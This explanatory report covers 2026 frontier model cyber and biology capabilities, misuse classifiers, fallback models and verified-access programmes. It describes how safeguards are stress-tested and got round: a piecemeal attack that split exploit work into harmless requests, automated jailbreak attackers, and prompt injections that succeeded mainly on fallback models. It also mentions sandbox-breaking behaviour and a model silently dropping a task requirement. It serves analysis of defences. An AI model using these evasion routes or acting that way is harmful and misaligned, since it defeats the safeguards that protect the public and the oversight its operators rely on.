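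Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at developing new biological weapons. Part of the evidence is a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, and both times it got stuck checking its own work. In one run, it dropped the requirement to avoid the second protein and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours.

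Three runs are very little evidence, and Anthropic didn't carry out expert testing or trials with human participants on Opus 5. Anthropic (2026) also reports results from a shorter test in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models. On this benchmark of designing proteins to a specification, Opus 5 scored 42.4% and Mythos 5 scored 40.4%. So Opus 5 could design proteins at least as well as Mythos 5 when the task was short and well defined, but it couldn't run a longer project that depended on the same skill.

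Later models also did better on well-defined tests than on open-ended work. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model for jobs such as summarising, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test of predicting RNA properties. But it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. Anthropic still treats Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer building a cheap general-purpose model in 2026 may therefore have to plan for dangerous biology skills whether or not it wanted them.

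### What could explain the gap

One explanation that fits the cyber results is that finding flaws is close to ordinary debugging, while exploiting them is a much more specialised skill that a model may be worse at without practice. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

But general improvement also seems to have made the models much better at exploitation. Anthropic says that neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had training aimed at cybersecurity. In the two months between their releases, working exploits on the Firefox test rose from 22 to 131, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99, while the average number of ExploitBench stages reached less than doubled. Modest improvement at each of an exploit's many steps would produce this pattern. These gains also count against the strongest version of Millidge's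 hypothesis, that a model needs direct training to become good at exploitation, although direct training could still explain part of Mythos Preview's lead.

It's also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from cyber training. The comparison with Mythos 5 measures the effect of withholding that training only if Mythos 5 received it. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without security tasks, as it says it did with Mythos Preview, then neither model had the training and something else must explain the difference.

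The biology experiment suggests one possible explanation, that Opus 5 has trouble with long projects of any kind. Hours of unproductive checking would hurt it on a difficult exploit as much as on a protein design. This would explain why it kept up with Mythos 5 on ExploitGym for two hours but not for six. AISI's results are evidence against this explanation, since its simulated attacks are also long and Opus 5 completed one in 8 of 10 attempts. But on the better-defended network, Opus 5 was less consistent in the later stages than the Mythos models.

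The models may differ in other ways too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed Opus 5's parameter count, architecture or training data. Two models with equal scores on a general index can also have different strengths. What counts as cyber training is also somewhat unclear. Any large collection of programming tasks will include fixing security bugs, so a model can get a good deal of relevant practice without any hacking exercises.

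Anthropic produced nearly all of these figures, and it knows far more about its training than outside readers do. It also has some commercial reason to present a widely available model as less dangerous than a restricted one. But the published scores do little to support that case, since they show Opus 5 scoring far higher than Opus 4.8. AISI's tests are the main outside check, and they put Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than most of Anthropic's own exploitation tests do.

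If a developer could reliably keep a model's skill at finding flaws and remove its skill at exploiting them, the trade-off would be attractive, because maintainers mainly need to know where the flaws are, while an attacker needs a working exploit. But maintainers would have to do more of the checking themselves. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could build exploits, which prove that a flaw is real and show how serious it is. The limited model would also still give a skilled attacker most of what they need, since they could write the exploit themselves or get help from another model.

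### How long the gap lasted

Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, widened the gap at first. It produced working exploits in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test. On ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts, more than twice as many as Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it reports matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. The model's general skills had caught up as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level with Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on most work. The Opus line had gone from well behind at exploitation to level or ahead in two months.

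If Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, general progress was enough to close the gap, and leaving out the training only delays the skill. If it added cyber tasks, the gap closed because the company gave up the restriction. Keeping the restriction might have held the skill back for longer, but only while the developer was willing to accept a model that was worse at security work than its rivals.

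Even a short delay can help, because it gives maintainers time to fix flaws before more people can exploit them. But Anthropic added safeguards to its cheaper models instead of relying on their weaker skills to keep them safe. It gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, even though Opus 5 was less able to exploit flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that by late September Anthropic had extended such safeguards to Sonnet 5.5, which is faster and cheaper than Opus 5.5 and is the first Sonnet model to have them.

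## What misuse filters cost the users of deployed models

The safeguards on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are misuse classifiers, which leave the models' skills intact. For users, the drawbacks are the computing power the classifiers use and the legitimate requests that go unanswered or go to a weaker model.

### How a misuse classifier works

A language model can check another model's conversations quite well, but running it on every request is expensive. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The main model already computes these, so the probe adds very little work and can check all traffic. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

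If the second classifier needs a fifth as much computation as the model it guards, running it on all traffic adds 20% to the computation, but running it only on the 5% that the probe passes on adds 1%. Anthropic has reported a similar drop. Its first system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), ran trained language models on every input and output, which added 23.7% to the computation and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 successor, which uses probes and two stages, added about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic aimed both systems mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than hacking in general.

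The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to block and allow that the developer uses to generate training examples. For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic also collected harmful exchanges, rewrote them to imitate known kinds of jailbreak, and added attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents because these make large-scale abuse possible.

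### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. It classifies about 99% of the requests correctly, yet 92% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier would still block about 100 legitimate requests and catch at most one harmful request.

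A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. In the example, a wider margin might catch the tenth harmful request but block 5% of the legitimate ones, or about 500. The classifier blocked about 11 legitimate requests for each of the first nine harmful ones it caught, but would block another 400 to catch the tenth. That might be worth doing to stop a pandemic virus but not a piece of ordinary malware. A better classifier can both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer legitimate ones, while moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

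The average also does not show who gets blocked. If biologists and security workers send 200 of the legitimate requests and all 100 mistaken blocks fall on them, they lose half their legitimate requests while other users lose none.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, returned in July from a US export restriction with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind the restriction in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic then described what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, using four categories:

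| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data, evading security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
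| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow it, apart from mistakes and the safety margin |

Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers stopped attacks in a test by one outside partner, which sent harmful single requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

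Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 passed routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of these handoffs were mistakes by the company's own standard. One person's early tests can't show how common such mistakes were, but they suggest that the classifier was reacting more to the subject of a request than to its danger.

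Opus 4.8's own safeguards also make it a weaker substitute in security work. CyberScoop notes that the model could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known software flaws from a description without those safeguards, but only 1% with them. A security worker blocked by the first filter may therefore run into a second.

### Nearly all of biology, then less of it

Anthropic started with a much cruder filter for biology, which blocked almost every question on the subject at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as the quickest way to get the model to people using it for other subjects. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

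Misuse filters are hard to make precise in biology because good and bad projects can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wants a weapon can describe the work as a project like these.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to spell out what was harmless, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the August version caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

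The 85% is a rough estimate of the share of earlier fallbacks that were avoidable. If the new classifier still blocks the professional research it is meant to block, at most about 15 in 100 of the earlier fallbacks came from such research, and the rest came from the safety margin or from error. But most of a professional biologist's requests may be among those 15. Some biologists had probably also stopped asking, so their share of the fallbacks would be smaller than their share of the loss.

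Researchers limited to the filtered model miss much of its help with drug design. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic advertised the new model as speeding up parts of drug design about tenfold, but that claim was based on the version with relaxed restrictions. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company, mocked the public version in a social media post: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

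### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the filters again in September and November. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the September figures, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Update | Cybersecurity | Biology | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | No change announced | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Most professional biology |
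| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session than Fable 5 | Same classifier as the August update | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws in compiled programs, life-science research and development |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 40% fewer | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

Multiplying the reductions suggests that Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did at launch, and about 9% as many biology requests. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different ways. Fable 5.2 also had 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1. If cybersecurity and biology account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity.

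Part of the September improvement came from a policy change rather than greater accuracy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 already was, so the classifier no longer blocks that work. The classifier still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need more often because they rarely have the source code. Even after the change, Fable 5.1 interrupted more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking.

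A developer could also reduce mistaken blocks by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic tested for this with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model, see which ones the filter blocked, and return to an earlier point to try again. The attacker tried to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files and sending the key to a server. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, so the filter seems to have improved at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1's filter caught everything in a separate test of harmful examples, which is reassuring but means the test couldn't detect a small decline. For Fable 5.2, the evidence is Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public and restricted versions are still one model.

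### What a small fallback rate means

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had a fallback. In *Claude Fable 5*, the security firm CovertSwarm accepts that most office workers would barely notice this, but adds that "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." The firm has an obvious interest in the matter, but Anthropic effectively agrees about the hardest security tasks. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill that the company treats Fable 5.1 as no better than Opus 4.8 at such work and didn't report separate scores.

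How often a filter interrupts a session also depends on the session's length. Anthropic had Fable 5.1 agents, sometimes working in teams, rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. The fallback model had to complete at least one turn in 72% of the attempts, but completed under 1% of all turns. If a filter blocks 0.5% of turns at random, a task with 250 turns has a 71% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.995²⁵⁰). Real blocks will tend to cluster in certain tasks, so the formula is only a guide, but a filter that hardly affects short chats can still interrupt most long projects.

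After a filter interrupts a conversation in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that the original request may then trigger the filter again. The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so users can set them off with text they didn't write. Software developers who connect to the model directly get no fallback unless they set one up.

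Anthropic charges users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage because, it says, its false positive rates are lower in the categories where it does charge. Fable 5 customers also had to let Anthropic keep all their traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, even if they never triggered a classifier. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible businesses opt out while it built a system that stores the data on their own servers.

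### Benchmark runs that the classifiers interrupted

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic attributing the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened, although none of the tasks was about hacking.

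Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the five-point gap is only about twice the uncertainty in the difference, and the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The gap is also better evidence about the old filter than about the one that Fable 5.1's users got. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5 had scored about 3 points higher than Fable 5. Even with the interruptions, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 (52.3%), so someone who uses Fable for this kind of work loses only part of the improvement over Opus 5.

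Other benchmarks penalized interruptions more heavily. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 got zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 still scored highest of the three Claude models tested, so either the safeguards intervened in fairly few tasks or the unfiltered model is much better than the other two. A zero overstates the loss for users who would have got an answer from Opus, but it is about right for users with no fallback.

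The fallback may also bring a security risk. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or file that an agent reads, meant to make the agent act against its user. paddo points to a test in which a strong automated attacker tried such injections on Fable 5.1 while it was coding. The filter sent 64% of the requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack was among those requests. None succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on fallback models.

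paddo concludes that the safety mechanism has become the weakest part of the product. The comparison is a little unfair to the fallback models, because the filter sends them the requests that look most dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might also have failed on some of those. But Anthropic accepts the general point. It found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused. A developer who replaces refusals with fallbacks to spare its users is relying on the older model's judgement in exactly the cases that worried it.

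### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 has another filter for work on building frontier language models. According to Anthropic, it covers a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for training a model across many machines, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips.

At launch, Anthropic planned to apply some of these restrictions without telling users. It would alter the request or steer the model so that Fable 5 gave less help, rather than pass the request to Opus. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of queries. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours. Users now see a notice when the model changes, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

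The secrecy had a practical purpose. A visible block shows an attacker which wording failed, which helps them find wording that works. To compensate, the developer may need to make the filter block more broadly, which can increase the number of mistaken blocks. But a hidden filter also makes answers it never changed harder to trust. If 0.03% of answers may be deliberately worse, any researcher who gets a poor answer about machine learning has reason to wonder whether the model or the filter was at fault. Without a notice that the filter intervened, a researcher might build an experiment on a weakened answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another tool.

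Users had trouble working out what was happening even with the visible filters. After Fable 5 returned in July, many complained that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. paddo recounts that an outside benchmarking group took a day to discover that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The usual case for misuse filters also doesn't fit this restriction well. Training a competing model isn't in itself seriously harmful, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to prevent it. The same is true of distillation, the copying of a model's abilities into another model, which Anthropic also filters, although it argues that someone could release the copy without safeguards. When a biologist loses access because of pandemic risk, the reason at least doesn't depend on the developer's market position.

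### Costs that a better classifier can't remove

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that kind of request. By this definition, a classifier could have no false positives and still block every penetration tester. The falling numbers in the announcements mostly measure error and the safety margin. Better training can keep reducing both, and the changes since June suggest that error and the margin caused a large part of the original burden on users.

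More training examples won't help the classifier much with the deliberate blocks. Anthropic itself says that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual-use work differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the text of a request rarely shows either.

A developer can reduce the burden on users by redrawing the categories, as Anthropic did when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic also aims to block the search for flaws only when widely available models couldn't find them, so the same work becomes permissible as competitors catch up, without any change in the classifier. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would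 give an attacker nothing new.

Blocked users lose only the difference in quality between the model they chose and the fallback, so a better fallback reduces their loss. Anthropic reduced the loss for biologists when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as their fallback. Security workers blocked on Fable 5.2 in November still got Opus 4.8, a model from May, even though Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A stronger fallback would have been more useful both to security workers and to any attackers among them.

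Tightening the filter further would soon mean blocking work that nobody considers dangerous. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws. Fable 5.1 never produced a working exploit on its own. The testers obtained four with the help of a weaker model, by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless pieces such as small utilities, fixes and explanations, without revealing the target. This is the piecemeal attack that Glukhov and colleagues described. Fable 5.1's help was limited, because the attack took a lot of manual work and the weaker model had to supply the critical steps. But Anthropic's policy allows each of the requests made to Fable 5.1, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block the same requests from programmers who make them every day.

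## Giving restricted capabilities to verified users

A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal, but a developer can find out who the user is before deciding what to allow. With structured access, the developer leaves the capability in the model and unlocks it for people who can show they need it for legitimate work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both came to rely on structured access for their models' most dangerous capabilities.

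### From GPT-3 to verified users

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022), Toby Shevlane described a dilemma for developers of large models. If they published a model, they lost control over how people used it, but if they kept it private, outside researchers couldn't study it and others couldn't benefit from it. Structured access was meant to avoid both problems by letting people use and study a model while the developer kept the only copy.

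His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers and companies could send text to the model and receive its replies, but couldn't download it. OpenAI banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone it caught breaking the rules. It could also withdraw the model altogether, which Shevlane thought would help with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, nobody can reverse them.

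OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were mostly about applications. Shevlane suggested going further by giving researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users had. Wybitul's 2025 framework, in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, also gives different users different access, but it applies the idea to dangerous knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. The developer and experts in each field sort sensitive outputs into categories by subject and risk.
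2. For each category, they choose a credential that a user must have.
3. As the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. A user who has it gets the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains which credential they would need.

For the biology of pathogens, the categories might look like this:

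| Risk | Example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Proof of identity |
| High | Details of viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

The first step would require the most work from experts. Existing biosafety rules mostly classify whole organisms, so the experts would have to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it and purifying it. They would then judge how often each part is used for harmless and for harmful purposes. Wybitul sees a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

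Most of the credentials already exist. An online identity check costs less than $2 per user, and each user needs only one. It leaves a record for investigators and may deter people who don't want to be identified, but it doesn't show that someone is qualified. For the high-risk categories, developers could use the certificates that governments issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

Wybitul considers three ways to carry out the third step. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, but might need dozens. It could instead confine each dangerous subject to a module inside one model and check the user's credentials whenever a module activates. This was only theoretical in 2025, but Roland and colleagues have since trained small models with modules that a developer can switch on and off. Or the developer could use misuse classifiers, which developers already had.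 When a classifier's result is uncertain, the system could log the answer and check it again instead of refusing.

### How credentials supply the missing context

Wybitul gives an example of a grey-zone question: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? Someone designing a vaccine might ask this, as might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. The framework uses the text to identify what the user is asking for and the credential to decide whether they may have it. A biosafety certificate is harder to fake than a research project described in a conversation.

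Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who ask such questions is malicious. If 80% of the legitimate users can get the credential but only 1% of the malicious ones can, about one in 80,000 people who receive answers is malicious. The credential reduces the malicious share by a factor of 80, but it also excludes a fifth of the legitimate users. It is still much better evidence of a person's identity than of their intentions.

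Requiring verification for requests a model used to answer makes it less useful to people who haven't been verified. For requests it already refused, verification can only help legitimate users, because it gives them a way to get an answer. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He based this on a search for biological keywords in the topics of a million conversations with Claude.

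Those conversations came from free and inexpensive consumer accounts. Few of these probably belong to professional virologists, who would need the credential for much of their work. But someone who passes the check no longer has to think about it, whereas a misuse classifier used without credentials may block the same person every day.

### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cybersecurity. In April the company added tiers that required stricter verification for stronger capabilities. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive work.

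Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Microsoft through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies were to use it for defence and share what they learned. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the total at about 40 organisations and contrasted this with OpenAI's attempt to reach defenders more widely. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

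The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for tasks such as checking that an exploit works. By October, security teams could also apply to Anthropic for several levels of access.

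Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Axios reports that Blue removes the cyber filters around the model, but removing them barely changed how the model responded to these requests, presumably because the model itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI provided a differently trained model for users who needed that help, whereas Anthropic offers one model with different classifiers. The test covered mostly offensive techniques, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

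The main programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who decides | What it unlocks | Monitoring | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations that protect important software | Anthropic, working with the US government since Mythos 5 | Mythos models for cyberdefence | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default on current Mythos models | Members are moving to the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program |
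| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams, and individuals for the lowest tier | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models with fewer cyber safeguards | Data retention, automated flags and human review by default | Open, with delays in the middle tier |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life-science research | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | Mythos models with safeguards meant for professional research | Data retention, as for other Mythos users | Open to applications |
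| OpenAI's Daybreak | Verified defenders | OpenAI | General models in Blue, specialised cyber models in Red | "Scope controls" and oversight | Running, with GPT-6 Cyber first going to selected customers in November |

OpenAI has a separate programme for biology. Applicants have to prove their identity and affiliation, and their research purpose has to fit their institution's mission.

Developers have also limited or delayed whole models. In August OpenAI postponed the release of Astra because it had reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's. In September OpenAI put limits on Astra, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release.

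### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, as they stood in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
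| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access resembles the credentials in Wybitul's framework. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Without that approval, a penetration test is a crime, but Anthropic mostly has to trust the team to get it.

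Anthropic sorts by task, which is coarser than Wybitul's scheme of sorting small pieces of knowledge. None of its tiers allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and members of the cyber programme still face the usual biology safeguards. Safeguards can also mistakenly block work that a member's tier allows.

For general scientific work, verification now makes little difference. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programmes matter to people whose work the classifiers deliberately block. That group grew in September because Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic directs researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program if their virology or toxicology requests now go to the weaker Opus 5.

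### Stolen and abused credentials

An attacker who can't get verified could steal the account of someone who has. If each verified user had a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their account or misusing it, independently of the others, an organisation with 75 Red Team users would have a 7% chance of at least one such case in a year. Across 100 organisations of that size, the chance would be 99.9%. As a programme grows, some abuse becomes almost certain even if the vetting is good, so the harm depends largely on how much an abuser can do before someone notices.

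Anthropic has tried to make stolen access less useful. Members must replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, so a thief can't use one for longer than that. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will require a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allow long-lived keys. For the two higher tiers, organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

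These measures do less to stop a legitimate member with bad intentions, so Anthropic relies on monitoring for such cases. It keeps members' data, and by default its staff can review conversations that an automated system has flagged. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

Anthropic is replacing that exemption with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which wasn't yet generally available in early December. Anthropic says the customer will store the data and, by default, carry out any human review, while automated monitoring continues. That should work well against a thief, since the customer also wants to catch them. It is a weaker defence if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer would be reviewing its own conduct.

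Anthropic could keep reviewing the highest-risk accounts itself, but then customers such as banks would have to share confidential material with an outside company. Linking people's identities to their requests also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, as Wybitul acknowledges. Better monitoring of members therefore reduces their privacy, one of the less visible drawbacks of structured access.

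### Small teams and poorer countries

A large bank can produce certificates and audit reports much more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Individuals can join Anthropic's lowest tier if they have a paid plan and government identification, but they can't get help with penetration testing or writing exploits. A capable independent researcher may therefore get less from the model than a mediocre tester at an accredited firm. OpenAI's biology requirements also favour people backed by an institution.

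An organisation's country can also affect whether it gets access. When Anthropic opened new tiers of its *Cyber Verification Program* in October, it listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including the local legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but an honest hospital or bank can't change its country's laws. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, and tbreak, a technology site, reported that access in the United Arab Emirates was unconfirmed.

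Wybitul proposes that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand where formal credentials are unavailable. But manual approval takes time, and Anthropic already has a backlog for Red Team Access.

Developers can also let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them access to it. When a verified team finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the patch is safer. Security firms can use Claude on their customers' behalf if Anthropic approves the service, and OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and a way for customers on Enterprise plans to scan their code with Mythos 5.

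These arrangements cover widely used software better than a regional hospital's own systems, which nobody else has a reason to inspect. They also work better for cybersecurity than for biology, because a patch can protect people who never used the model, while virologists need their own access to do their research. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. That lowers the price, but biologists whose work the classifiers block still need verification.

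### Companies as gatekeepers

Structured access gives a developer a great deal of power over other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a "new power center", in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic reviews those applications too.

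Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and runs on Mythos, and must also approve each product or service that other firms want to sell using the unlocked models. In December it was accepting applications for products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and for services in which the firm's own staff operate the model. It wasn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This restriction has a good safety reason, since such products could pass the capability to people nobody has checked. But it also limits competition with Claude Security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind a particular rejection.

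Competition between developers helps somewhat, because a firm that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI. But competition could also make both companies too lenient, since each loses customers by rejecting applicants.

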